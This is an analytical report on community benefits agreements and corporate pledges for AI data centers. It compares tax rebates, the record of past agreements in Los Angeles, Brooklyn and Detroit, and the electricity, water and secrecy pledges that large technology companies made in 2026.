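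Payments can be divided very unevenly, as in Warrenton. The sheriff's department would get $45 million and the emergency services board $30 million, both over 15 years, though the board's share depends on the state approving a sales tax exemption. The school district gets $100,000. To create the local tax break, the city takes title to the equipment and leases it back, using bonds of up to $85 billion. The bonds, which the Federation notes equal about $10 million for each of Warrenton's 8,429 residents, serve mainly to keep the equipment off the tax roll, so their total is better read as the amount of equipment the tax break could cover.

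The Federation lists no community payment for El Paso. The city rebates 80% of its property tax if the developer maintains an $800 million investment and 50 jobs. The first phase alone is worth an estimated $110 million to the company, or $2.2 million for each required job, well above the $1.5 million per job that Nevada's deals cost. Texas law may partly explain these terms, because it prevents local governments from requiring community benefits agreements, according to the World Resources Institute.

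Frederick County's package is the largest and the least settled. The developer would pay more than $110 million toward listed projects, including school renovations, parks, a fire engine and a workforce training center, and the county could move money among them without the developer's consent. The developer would cap noise at the property line at 55 decibels, about a thirtieth of the sound energy of the 70 that zoning permits. It would also pay for the county to build a system for reusing treated wastewater. Once the system is built, the site's maximum allocation of drinking water would fall from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000.

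It is unclear whether this contract is in force. The Federation describes it as executed and, in the same passage, as available for public comment. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* presents it as an offer. Either way, the payments are not yet due. The county reached the agreement after Maryland's Supreme Court blocked a referendum that could have undone the project's zoning.

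### Cedar Rapids: $18 million received, $529 million returned

In Cedar Rapids, the developer will put $18 million into a betterment fund over the life of the project. The city will rebate 70% of the developer's property tax for 20 years, subject to limits that bring the estimated total to $529 million. The developer will pay about 3.4 cents into the fund for each dollar of the estimated rebate.

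The ratio of the rebate to the fund is not quite the right comparison, because the company gets the $529 million rebate only if it builds. Property taxes on the site could reach $1 billion, so the public would keep about $471 million after the rebate, or $489 million with the fund. If the company would otherwise have built in another county, Cedar Rapids would have received neither the tax nor the fund, and the deal leaves it $489 million better off. If the company would have come anyway, the public could have collected the full $1 billion, and the deal costs it $511 million.

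The truth depends on the but-for share, which for a single project is a probability. The table uses the highest tax estimate and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| But-for share | Expected revenue without the deal | Revenue with the deal | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 489 | +489 |
| 90% | 100 | 489 | +389 |
| 51% | 490 | 489 | About 0 |
| 30% | 700 | 489 | −211 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 489 | −511 |

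At least on these figures, a city council that thinks the odds are better than even should sign. The share of projects that come only because of a rebate can also be higher for a town than for its state, since a developer who has already decided on eastern Iowa may still be choosing between counties. But the region as a whole gains nothing from a rebate that moves a data center twenty miles.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the site's public improvements, which Cedar Rapids must design and build while the developer pays for little beyond easements and rights-of-way. It also leaves out the 75% the city will return of a fee it receives from the electricity provider for each data center, and it treats a dollar in year 20 as equal to a dollar today. In a deal like this one, the rebate percentage matters far more than the betterment fund, although councils and newspapers give such funds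 a great deal of attention. Without the fund, the break-even share would be 53% instead of 51%.

### Whether to sign

The practical case for signing an agreement is strongest where a town can't refuse the project. In February 2025 Lancaster's zoning officer advised the developers that data centers were already a permitted use on both sites, and they relied on that advice to buy the land and begin demolition. Without an agreement, the city would probably have had the same buildings with no water cap and no $20 million. Local business groups were more hopeful in a letter published by the Lancaster Chamber (2025), saying they expected the sustainability fund to bring lasting benefits and the project to widen access to AI tools and training.

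Brookings calls agreements between developers and communities necessary, and the World Resources Institute also argues for them. The institute says a contract can cover the needs of one neighborhood in a way that a zoning code cannot, and can bind a developer where state and local rules are weak or missing. It also warns that agreements don't replace regulation, and that for some communities no agreement could make a huge data center welcome.

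Opponents in Lancaster object to how the city negotiated as much as to what it got. The community group Lancaster Stands Up reported receiving a version of the text only two days before the council vote. If residents can't read a community benefits agreement in time, it is one mainly in name, because officials and the company have chosen the benefits between them. Other local governments also keep talks private. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed nondisclosure agreements, according to the World Resources Institute. The institute suggests giving an elected community board its own place in the negotiations and making developers pay for the town's lawyers and engineers. Developers may resist both measures, partly because they would slow a deal down.

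Some residents object to the money itself. In June 2026 the developer NorthPoint sent every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a letter promising a conditional "grant" of $10,000 (TechSpot, *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000*, 2026). Many said no, and the headline of eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026) quotes one resident.

Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia's Sabin Center, told Spotlight PA (2026) that informal donations from developers aren't always enforceable. Anti-bribery laws also make it difficult for a local government to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for an approval. It can, however, bind a developer to terms connected with the harm a project may do, such as limits on water use or payments for the fire service. Lancaster's draft states that the agreement was not a condition of any permit. A town can easily justify a new fire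 engine for a site full of batteries and generators, but a check to every household is harder to connect to any particular harm. Some residents might reasonably prefer the $10,000 to a fund whose spending the developer helps to direct.

Critics of subsidies also object that an agreement can make a poor tax deal look generous. The Federation recommends that future agreements follow Lancaster in granting no tax breaks, and that governments offer incentives only if the terms can be reopened after five years, because nobody knows what these buildings will be worth. One local official it interviewed said incentives were necessary to attract data centers but warned against giving "away the store". A town that grants no tax breaks still has no say over the state's exemption on servers.

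Some governments are now trying to replace case-by-case bargaining over these terms with general rules. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered the state's environmental regulator to review data center permits only after the developer has won local approval and made binding commitments on energy costs, the environment, jobs and openness, according to the Pennsylvania governor's office (2026). The order also bans nondisclosure agreements for these projects. Memphis, Tennessee, passed an ordinance in 2025 that reserves 25% of the property tax from AI data centers for public projects within five miles of them. That share doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill or a negotiator's skill, although the amount still depends on how much tax the data centers pay.

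## The record of earlier community benefits agreements

Most of the promises data center developers have signed are not yet due, so evidence on whether such agreements are kept has to come from older ones, which covered sports arenas, offices, hotels and housing. These are a better guide to some promises than to others. Payments, deadlines, reports and the right to sue work in much the same way for any building. But an arena district employs hundreds or thousands of people in jobs that need little training, so a local hiring clause can do far more there than at a data center.

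Few researchers have checked whether community benefits agreements were kept. Marantz (2015), in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, cites an estimate that between 17 and 50 such agreements existed in the United States by 2008. Tulane University's law school reviewed 18 of them in 2011 and rated ten as successfully implemented, according to Bhusal, who writes on an activist website. Detailed studies of single agreements are even rarer. The two best-known agreements, in Los Angeles and Brooklyn, turned out very differently, although the Brooklyn negotiators had studied the Los Angeles contract.

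### Los Angeles: the Staples Center agreement

The Los Angeles contract grew out of a broken verbal promise. In the 1990s the developer AEG told unions that workers at the Staples Center, its new downtown arena, would earn a living wage, which the city sets above the legal minimum. Once AEG had its city subsidies, it argued that the living wage rule did not apply to it, and the unions had to bargain again (Saito and Truong 2014, *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement*).

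AEG then proposed L.A. Live, a $2.5 billion district of hotels, theaters and condominiums next to the arena. This time five unions, 21 community organizations and more than 300 residents negotiated together. They could have delayed the project by suing under California's environmental review law, but in 2001 they gave up that threat in return for a written contract. The coalition could enforce the contract in court without waiting for the city to act. People often call it the Staples Center agreement, though it doesn't cover the arena.

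| Promise | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for parks and recreation, with the projects finished in five years | AEG paid; the park was on time, the recreation center almost six years late | Kept in part |
| One affordable home, built or subsidized, for every five homes in the district | Developers met the number after the city capped their cost per home | Rewritten |
| Goal: a living wage in 70% of permanent jobs | Met by 2013, according to AEG's only report | Impossible to check before 2013 |
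| Goal: half of all jobs for local low-income people and similar groups | No hiring reports available | Impossible to check |

Vague wording weakened the housing promise. The contract required developers to "develop or cause to be developed" the affordable homes but didn't say how much they had to spend. At first the city made up for this by refusing permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until 40 affordable ones existed. In 2005, after AEG had sold some of its land, the city let developers pay a flat $40,000 per home instead, with no adjustment for inflation. Coalition members objected that $40,000 wasn't enough to build a home, but the contract's wording gave them little basis for a lawsuit. Marantz estimates that the developers paid about $13.2 million, roughly a tenth of what the 366 homes cost. Public money and bank financing covered most of the rest.

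More than half of the homes were dormitory rooms for young people in a job training program, although the contract gave priority to families. A coalition lawyer objected, but the coalition dropped the objection in exchange for $400,000 for a land trust, a nonprofit that buys land to keep housing affordable. In 2012 the trust bought a 48-unit apartment building.

Saito and Truong judge the housing record more favorably. AEG owed 45 affordable homes for its own 224 condominiums and earned credit for 120, all finished years before the condominiums opened. Both accounts are accurate, since AEG supplied more homes than it owed but paid a small part of their cost. Another developer paid $8 million toward the dormitory and then, in the recession, never built its own condominiums. The affordable rooms exist because it paid early. Under the Lancaster agreement, by contrast, almost no money is due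 until a construction loan closes.

Some of these benefits might have arrived without any contract. A federal tax credit required a 264-unit development a block away, which had no benefits agreement, to set aside the same 20% share for poorer tenants, with stricter income limits. But that development had no three- or four-bedroom apartments, and the L.A. Live money helped build some. AEG could also subtract its $1 million for parks from fees it would have owed the city anyway. Coalition members did not necessarily mind. One of their lawyers told Marantz that they wanted money they could control, because the usual fees "disappeared" into a city account.

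The jobs promises were only goals, but the hiring program shows how a goal can still produce results. At the first job fair, more than 3,000 people applied for about 300 jobs, and few of the coalition's roughly 200 candidates were hired. AEG then reserved hiring sessions for the coalition. Only 3% of its candidates failed background and drug checks, compared with almost 40% of applicants from the general public, and AEG could spend less on advertising. A hiring manager told Saito and Truong that the savings alone made the project worthwhile. The coalition placed 338 workers by the end of 2007 and more than 120 at a new cinema in 2009. Most jobs at the arena and L.A. Live were part-time, with about 300 full-time positions and nearly 1,700 part-time ones.

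Saito and Truong conclude that AEG met its goals. Marantz disagrees about hiring, and his argument is stronger, because the goal was half of all jobs in any six-month period and nobody has published figures for any such period. The contract made a nonprofit, partly funded by AEG, responsible for yearly hiring reports. Marantz repeatedly asked the nonprofit for these reports without success, and neither AEG nor the city clerk had any record of them.

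AEG was required to file a yearly wage report with the city but filed none until 2014. It submitted the first on the day Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for it. The report showed that the district had reached its goal of 70% living wage jobs by 2013, but a city law and union contracts already covered many of the jobs, and the agreement counted any union job as a living wage job, whatever it paid.

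### Brooklyn: Atlantic Yards

Forest City Ratner proposed the $4.9 billion Atlantic Yards project in 2003, planning a basketball arena and more than a dozen towers on 22 acres, according to Penn IUR's *Atlantic Yards Case Study* (2020), a university study. In June 2005 the company signed a benefits agreement with eight community organizations. Mayor Michael Bloomberg signed only as a witness, and the state agency in charge of the project has said the agreement is outside its purview, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2016), a blog by the journalist Norman Oder. Only the eight organizations could enforce the agreement.

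The developer also paid at least some of the signatories. Atlantic Yards Report (2006) pointed out at the time that signatories in Los Angeles had agreed to take no money from their developer. Gib Veconi, a member of an opposition group, predicted in WNYC's *As Barclays Opens, Neighbors Still Grumble* that organizations funded by the developer would never enforce the contract against it.

The promise of an independent monitor was broken. At a public meeting in 2004, a Forest City executive promised a monitor with no ties to anyone who had negotiated the agreement, and the contract called for one "as soon as reasonably practicable". The groups' spokeswoman acknowledged in 2006 that the developer had not yet funded one. Five years later, none of the eight groups had tried to enforce the clause, according to Atlantic Yards Report (2011). City Limits, a New York news outlet, later confirmed that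 the agreement never had an independent monitor.

Without the reports on jobs and contracts that the monitor was supposed to provide, other promises became harder to judge. *What Ever Happened to the Atlantic Yards Community Benefits Agreement*, a review in the Brooklyn newspaper Our Time Press, says residents heard that the project would bring 10,000 jobs, a promise that is impossible to check without those reports.

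The housing promise has been kept in part, and late. Work on the first apartment tower, where half the homes were to be subsidized, began only in 2013. Greenland, the Chinese company that now controls the site apart from the arena, told City Limits that the project had produced more than 1,300 affordable homes, along with a school and a health center. Bruce Ratner, the original developer, has since said of the affordable homes still missing, "It's got to be the government and it always has been," as quoted in Oder's *If Affordable Housing Over Railyards Doesn't Work*.

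Much of this record relies on the work of Oder, a persistent critic of the project, but the absence of a monitor is not in dispute.

### Detroit: an ordinance instead of a single contract

In 2016 Detroit became the first major American city to require benefits agreements by law. Voters chose the weaker of two proposals, which applies to projects of at least $75 million that receive $1 million or more in city property tax breaks or city land. The rejected proposal would have covered projects of $15 million or more and given residents their own contract with the developer.

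In Detroit, a nine-member neighborhood advisory council negotiates with the developer of each project. Residents elect two members, the planning department picks four, and city council members pick three, all from residents nominated by their neighbors. The talks usually last two or three months. *Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance* (Saha, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five people who had served on these advisory councils, one of whom said the project was already settled before the talks began. City officials replied that they had to balance a fair process against keeping a project viable.

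The process continues to produce agreements. In November 2026, eight of nine members backed the deal for the Renaissance Center, a downtown complex (Cunningham, 2026, *RenCen project*). The city council then approved key parts of the $2.2 billion redevelopment by 7 votes to 2 (Ulcinaite, 2026, *Detroit City Council approves $2.2B Renaissance Center redevelopment plan to move forward*).

Once the city council approves an agreement, it becomes part of the developer's contract with the city, and only the city can enforce it. A city department reports twice a year on every commitment. These are the totals from its December 2025 summary, Zander (2025), in *Community Benefits Ordinance Biannual Report*:

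| Project and year | Commitments | Completed | On track | Not started | Off track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Central Station (Ford), 2018 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detroit Pistons headquarters, 2017 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stellantis car plant, 2019 | 67 | 60 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Michigan and Church, 2021 | 62 | 52 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| The Mid, 2019 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| District Detroit, 2023 | 100 | 14 | 36 | 50 | 0 |
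| All others | 298 | 61 | 184 | 49 | 4 |
| Total | 620 | 254 | 236 | 126 | 4 |

Developers had completed 41% of their commitments, and the city rated fewer than 1% as off track. For agreements from 2017 to 2019, developers had completed 56%.

The city has no category for late commitments. It calls a commitment on track if the developer has taken any action toward it, and not started if the developer has taken none, according to Zander and Mallett (2025), *Biannual Community Benefits Report*. After six years, none of the 26 commitments for The Mid had started, but the city classed none as off track. If they depend on construction that never began, they are not yet due, but the summary doesn't give due dates.

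The tally also gives every commitment the same weight, so Stellantis's promise of $5.8 million for workforce development counts the same as its promise to obey pollution laws. In August 2021 the city reported no problems at the plant while neighbors were complaining of odors and irritated eyes and throats. State regulators began citing the company for air quality violations the next month. The city rated the pollution promise as off track in 2022 but never sent the case to the city council, which can reclaim subsidies. Stellantis agreed to pay about $283,000 to settle with the state, none of which was to go to the neighborhood. As of 2024, the council had not punished any developer under the ordinance.

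Of these agreements, Ford's for the old Michigan Central train station is the closest to a technology company's, since the area around the station is now used for testing vehicles. Ford promised $5 million for job training, $2.5 million for the city's affordable housing fund and $2.5 million for neighborhood improvements. The city lists all 43 of Ford's commitments as completed, but its summary does not show how the money was spent or how many people found work through the training.

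Ford, the Pistons and Stellantis made 22% of the commitments and account for half of those completed. This may be because each was building for its own use and didn't need to find tenants or buyers first. If so, a hyperscale company building for itself may be a safer partner than a developer still looking for a tenant.

Some of the promised benefits that were delivered would have happened without the agreements. *Early Lessons From Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance* (Berglund, 2021), as cited by Saha and colleagues, found that at least 20% of the benefits in the first ten agreements duplicated existing policies. Estimates of the benefits' value also vary widely. For one hospital and housing development, the developer claimed more than $600 million, while the Sugar Law Center, a nonprofit that monitors the ordinance, put the true value closer to $9 million.

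The ordinance did not apply to a $400 million Amazon distribution center, because Amazon took no city tax incentives. It presumably would not apply to a data center that relied only on a state sales tax exemption either.

### What the kept promises had in common

Developers most reliably delivered fixed sums. AEG paid its $1 million for parks in full, and Detroit lists Ford's payments as complete. Deadlines helped less. The Los Angeles recreation center had one and still opened almost six years late. Developers can also meet hiring goals if somebody keeps records. *Follow-Up Audit of the Golden1 Center Local Hiring and Business Involvement* (Oseguera and Ahrary, 2017) found that the developer of Sacramento's basketball arena appeared to have met its local hiring goals, but the city's auditors lacked the documents to judge its use of local businesses.

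Community groups in Los Angeles and Brooklyn had the right to sue, but it made less difference than advocates might expect. Marantz found no evidence that the Los Angeles coalition used it to enforce wages, though the coalition's legal objection to the dormitory did win money for the land trust. In Brooklyn the right was of little use because the groups that held it depended on the developer. New York's Yankee Stadium agreement had a similar weakness, since the team signed it with four elected officials rather than a community coalition.

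None of the three cases had an independent monitor, so their records can't show whether one works. Detroit's city department comes closest, and outsiders can at least use its reports to count commitments. In early 2020 it had one employee dedicated to checking compliance, and the 11 projects that went through the process between 2017 and 2021 carry more than 375 commitments. Many places that host data centers are much smaller than Detroit, and Columbia Law School warns that they may lack the staff and money to enforce a contract against a large company.

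The World Resources Institute blames past failures on vague language, missing monitors and weak enforcement. The Federation of American Scientists argues that agreements usually fail because of the process and enforcement, not because communities ask for the wrong things. The Los Angeles housing clause is a counterexample. Experienced lawyers negotiated it and the coalition could enforce it, but the neighborhood still lost most of the clause's value because one phrase was left undefined.

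A developer is also better at keeping its promises while it still needs something from the local government or community. AEG was seeking more than $200 million in hotel tax rebates, which the city council approved in 2005. Saito and Truong think that needing the coalition's support probably encouraged AEG to comply. A data center company that builds in phases could be in the same position for years, unless the town grants every approval at the start.

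## Pledges on electricity bills, water and pollution

The agreements in Los Angeles and Brooklyn each covered one site, and someone signed them on the neighborhood's behalf. In 2026 the largest technology companies began making promises to all their host communities, mostly about electricity bills and water. No community is a party to these promises, so residents and councils cannot enforce them. The results are clearest for the few promises that overlap with utility rules or city ordinances, which officials can enforce.

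### The pledges of 2026

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on January 13, makes five commitments, on electricity, water, jobs, property tax and AI training. On electricity, Microsoft promises to ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including new equipment, but the regulators decide whether to agree. On water, it promises to improve its water-use intensity (the water it uses per unit of energy) by 40% by 2030, return more water to each district than it withdraws, and publish its water use by region. The plan covers data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not space it rents from others. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the company would reach its goals. In April, Microsoft's *Building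 AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (2026) extended the same principles to its Canadian sites.

In January, the same month as Microsoft's plan, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) committed the company to "paying our own way on energy" at every campus in its Stargate data center program, so that its operations don't raise local electricity prices. The method varies by site. In Wisconsin, its partners would pay for all the new power infrastructure through a special rate. In Michigan, the project pays for a new battery, while the utility's existing plants supply the power. In Texas, a partner plans to build generation and storage for most of what the campus needs. The partners, including Oracle, Vantage and Related Digital, appear to be the ones dealing with the utilities. If one of them fell short, the utility would probably have a claim against that partner and not against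 OpenAI.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has pledged to pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It goes further than OpenAI or Microsoft by also promising to cover the price increases its demand causes where it hasn't brought new power plants online. It says it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate those increases. Most of the other pledges refer to costs in general or to lines and substations. Anthropic's promise on prices would be the hardest for an outsider to check, because the amount owed depends on an estimate and the company hasn't specified how it will be made. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic promises only to explore "further ways" to address the effect on prices.

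President Trump brokered the broadest pledge on March 4. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as the seven signatories. According to the Federal Register proclamation *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs. They also promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need, pay for all new delivery infrastructure, and negotiate separate rates that they pay whether or not they use the electricity.

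The Ratepayer Protection Pledge has no penalty and no monitor, so "guarantee" is a strong word for it. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes it as voluntary and non-regulatory. The energy news service Argus Media reported that the White House did not specify how anyone would track compliance. The environmental law group Earthjustice pointed out that the pledge may not cover the subsidiaries and special-purpose companies that often sign the contracts with utilities. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubted on the day of the signing that it would protect households. In July the president opened the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers, according to tED magazine's *Trump Administration Expands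 Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

Garman (2026), the head of Amazon's cloud business, announced the company's "Data Center Commitment" on October 2 in *The race our nation can't afford to lose*. Amazon says its electricity payments already cover the power its sites use and any grid upgrades they require. It promises to publish its energy and water use every year, and to ensure that backup generators at new sites meet Tier 4, the strictest federal emissions standard for diesel engines. It also promises to put more than $1 billion into data center counties over five years, for tuition-free community college, energy-saving home improvements and job training in the trades, according to Capelouto (2026) in *Amazon launches new data center commitments*.

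Amazon could keep its $1 billion promise while cutting its yearly community spending by about 40%. ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) reports that Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion over the previous three years in communities with many of its data centers. That is about $333 million a year, compared with $200 million a year under the new promise. Both totals are minimums and may not count the same things, so spending may not fall.

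| Undertaking | Who can check it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: rates that cover the cost of serving it | State utility regulators | Company cites arrangements in Wyoming and Wisconsin |
| Microsoft: 40% better water-use intensity | Mostly Microsoft | Not yet due until 2030 |
| OpenAI: no increase in local electricity prices | State regulators, site by site | Plans announced for three states |
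| Anthropic: cover its effect on prices | Utilities and experts it works with | Depends on estimates still to come |
| Seven companies: no increase in household costs | Nobody assigned | No tracking method announced |
| Amazon: annual energy and water figures | Anyone, once published | First figures due by October 2027 |

### Two ways a data center raises other people's bills

A data center often needs new lines, substations or power plants. Unless a regulator orders otherwise, the utility spreads much of that cost over all its customers. PJM runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Customers in seven PJM states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made to serve data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

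The other way is through market prices, and it can affect people who live far from any data center. In some regions, including PJM's, the grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks and sets the price by auction. If demand grows faster than supply, this capacity price rises, and every utility pays the higher price for all the capacity its customers need.

> The utility that serves Alder Falls supplies 200,000 homes, which need 500 megawatts at peak. New data centers elsewhere in the region raise the capacity price from $50 to $250 per megawatt per day. The utility's yearly capacity cost for those homes rises from $9 million to $46 million, which adds about $15 a month to each bill.

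Even if the data centers in this example had paid for every line and substation they needed, bills would still have gone up. Only extra supply, or lower demand at peak hours, brings the capacity price back down. So "build" and "buy" are not quite equivalent in the White House pledge, because a company that contracts for power from an existing plant takes that power away from someone else. OpenAI's battery in Michigan helps at peak hours but generates no electricity.

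Amazon rejects much of this argument. Garman calls it "misleading" to blame data centers for rising rates, because prices have fallen in some states that have many of them, such as Indiana and Mississippi, and because the old grid needed the investment anyway. Some economists estimate that data centers raise rates overall, and others that they lower them. But statewide averages can obscure who paid for a particular substation, which is what the companies' pledges address.

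### How a tariff turns a pledge into a debt

A tariff is a schedule of prices and terms that a state regulator approves and a utility must apply to every customer it covers. A regulator can create a separate rate class for very large users, which separates the cost of serving them from the cost of serving homes. It can also require a minimum payment, so that a data center that uses less power than it reserved still pays for most of what the utility built to serve it.

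*Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), an Inside the Suits page that tracks Amazon's promises, describes such a tariff at Indiana Michigan Power. The tariff covers customers that need at least 70 megawatts at one site, or 150 across several, so a company can't easily avoid it by splitting a campus in two. The customer must sign a contract for at least 12 years and pay an exit fee if it cuts its reserved capacity by more than 20%. Each month it pays for at least 80% of its contracted capacity or of its highest demand in the past 11 months, whichever is greater.

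Suppose a data center near Alder Falls reserves 500 megawatts under these terms. The utility charges $20 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand, an invented price, and needs $9 million a month to pay for the plants and lines it built for the site. If households bear any shortfall, the bills work out like this:

| What the data center does | Monthly charge without a minimum | Added to each household's bill | Monthly charge with the 80% minimum | Added to each household's bill |
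|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 500 megawatts | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| Uses only 200 megawatts | $4 million | $25 | $8 million | $5 |
| Shuts down | $0 | $45 | $8 million | $5 |

With the minimum, a half-empty building costs each household $5 a month instead of $25. But power plants and lines last for decades, so if the company leaves after year 12, other customers may have to pay off the remaining cost. The minimum also doesn't affect the capacity price. The tariff does require collateral from large customers, which matters when the customer is a shell company with few assets.

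On October 27, Amazon stated that in Indiana Michigan Power's territory it guarantees payment for at least 80% of its projected demand, whether or not it uses the capacity. Three days later, Inside the Suits checked this against the utility's published tariff and found it accurate, so the guarantee counts as kept on evidence from outside the company. It is weak evidence of Amazon's goodwill, however, because Indiana's regulator imposed these terms in February 2025, and any data center of that size would owe the same. The tariff also doesn't settle Amazon's larger claim that it covers 100% of the electricity costs of its data centers there.

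Amazon says it has taken part in rate cases in five states, including Indiana, to make sure it pays the full cost of serving its sites. Companies can use these cases to help write the rules that will bind them, and regulators can compare the companies' requests with their public promises.

Congress came close to writing part of the pledge into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have set a federal standard for utilities to charge a large data center the full cost of the upgrades it needs. The House passed it by 417 to 3 on September 16. Two weeks later, a Senate motion to take it up failed because it received 57 votes and needed 60. Amazon published its commitment two days after that vote. Without a federal standard, a household's protection depends on its state regulator and its utility.

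### The promise to stop using secrecy agreements

Amazon's October post also promises openness: "We no longer use nondisclosure agreements with the government agencies we work with". Microsoft and Google have said they no longer require officials to sign them, and Meta says it is reviewing its practice, according to *It's impossible to build without them*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). The report does not name OpenAI, whose talks in Effingham County involved such an agreement. In the same month, several Senate Democrats published a report accusing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft of using these agreements to shut out the public.

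Residents can check this promise more easily than most other promises because an agreement that a county signs is usually a public record. An agreement with Amazon dated after October 2, 2026 would break the promise. Inside the Suits classes it as not yet due because it applies to each new site as it comes.

But a community could learn about a project late even if every company kept its word. Critics and other developers told the Associated Press that technology companies often hide behind a code name and a developer who deals with the local government. Amazon's statement covers its own agreements with agencies. It doesn't mention agreements that an independent developer signs before Amazon takes over a site, or agreements with private utilities and landowners. It also doesn't release officials from agreements they signed earlier. A company could close most of these gaps by promising to identify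 itself before the first public vote.

### Water: forecasts, averages and meters

Microsoft could meet its goal of improving water-use intensity by 40% and still use more water, because the goal covers only water used per unit of energy. If the company meets the goal and its data centers consume two-thirds more energy by 2030, its total water use will be unchanged. If they consume twice as much energy, it will be 20% higher. Microsoft's promise to return more water than it withdraws covers total use, but the result depends on how the company converts projects into gallons. It counts both repaired leaks in city pipes, which put water straight back into supply, and restored wetlands, which refill aquifers slowly and may not help a town during a dry summer.

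The standard measure of efficiency is liters of water per kilowatt-hour. Amazon reports 0.12, Microsoft 0.27 for fiscal year 2025, and the industry average is 0.84, according to the sustainability news site Trellis. These figures allow a rough estimate for any proposed site. For a data center that runs at 100 megawatts all day, they work out as follows:

| Efficiency | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons a day at 100 megawatts |
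|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.12 | 76,000 |
| Microsoft | 0.27 | 171,000 |
| Industry average | 0.84 | 533,000 |

Garman writes that Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, as much as 42 households. At Amazon's reported efficiency, that would serve only about 17 megawatts, so the average seems to reflect fairly small buildings. A town considering a 100-megawatt campus should expect roughly six times as much water use. It should also ask about use on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling uses most of its water, because a yearly average doesn't show the peak.

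OpenAI's Effingham campus is projected to use 30,000 gallons of water a day for 3,200 megawatts. At full power, that is about one-eightieth of the water Amazon uses per kilowatt-hour. A rate that low is possible if the cooling liquid circulates in a closed loop and hardly any evaporates, as OpenAI says of its Stargate campuses. The company quotes the mayor of Abilene, Texas, who said its site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Both figures are forecasts that only meters at the sites can confirm.

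Residents need water-meter readings for each site to check these pledges, but the figures companies have promised to publish may not include them. Microsoft will report by region, and a region can contain many buildings. Amazon has promised annual figures, but a company-wide total would not show a town how much water its local site uses. The local water utility usually has the readings, so a contract that makes them public, or caps daily use as Lancaster's does, is more useful to residents than a corporate report.

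Data centers' water use matters most to small utilities. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a summary of an expert workshop held in Atlanta in November 2025, reports that data centers typically draw on municipal systems designed for homes and shops. A large new customer can force a utility to expand years earlier than planned, and residents may then pay higher water rates. Many new Georgia data centers are being built south of Atlanta, where the state's environmental agency considers the local supply too small for large municipal or industrial use.

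Microsoft says it worked with the city of Quincy, Washington, where groundwater was already under pressure, to build a plant that treats and recirculates its data centers' cooling water. It gives no figures for the water saved. The Quincy plant exists, though, while xAI's counterpart in Memphis has become an example of a promise not kept on time.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its first large data center, Colossus 1, in south Memphis, Tennessee. Its second, Colossus 2, is in the city's Whitehaven neighborhood, just north of the Mississippi line, and draws much of its power from gas turbines across the line in Southaven. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI. It and the city have made three promises whose progress outsiders can follow.

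| Promise | When and by whom | What existed by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume building a wastewater recycling plant by early 2027 | The mayor, for the company, in June 2026; the company by letter in September | An unfinished plant, with work due to restart in January | Not yet due |
| Remove all 69 temporary turbines | The company, in July 2026 | At least 11 removed by August | Not yet due |
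| Spend a quarter of AI data centers' city property tax nearby | The city, by ordinance, in 2025 | About $3.26 million set aside and a $2 million program open | Kept so far |

The plant would let xAI's data center cool its servers with treated wastewater instead of drinking water, but the company started building it and then stopped. *Tensions Between Council and Mayor's Office Emerge in Committee Hearing on xAI* (Sells, 2026) reported that city council members demanded clarity about the plant at a committee hearing on June 9, 2026. Mayor Paul Young then said that the company's president, Michael Nicolls, was "committed to resuming construction" no later than the first quarter of 2027. *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* (Johnson, 2026) reported that residents wanted that commitment in writing.

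A September letter promised that work on the plant would resume in January, and city officials confirmed this on November 20, according to Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI's wastewater-treatment plant will resume*. The letter is better than a remark passed on by a mayor because it sets a date that people can quote back to the company, but it is still only a pledge to restart construction. The restart verdict in the table is lenient because the company had already let the original project slip, and the city still won't have a working plant when construction resumes.

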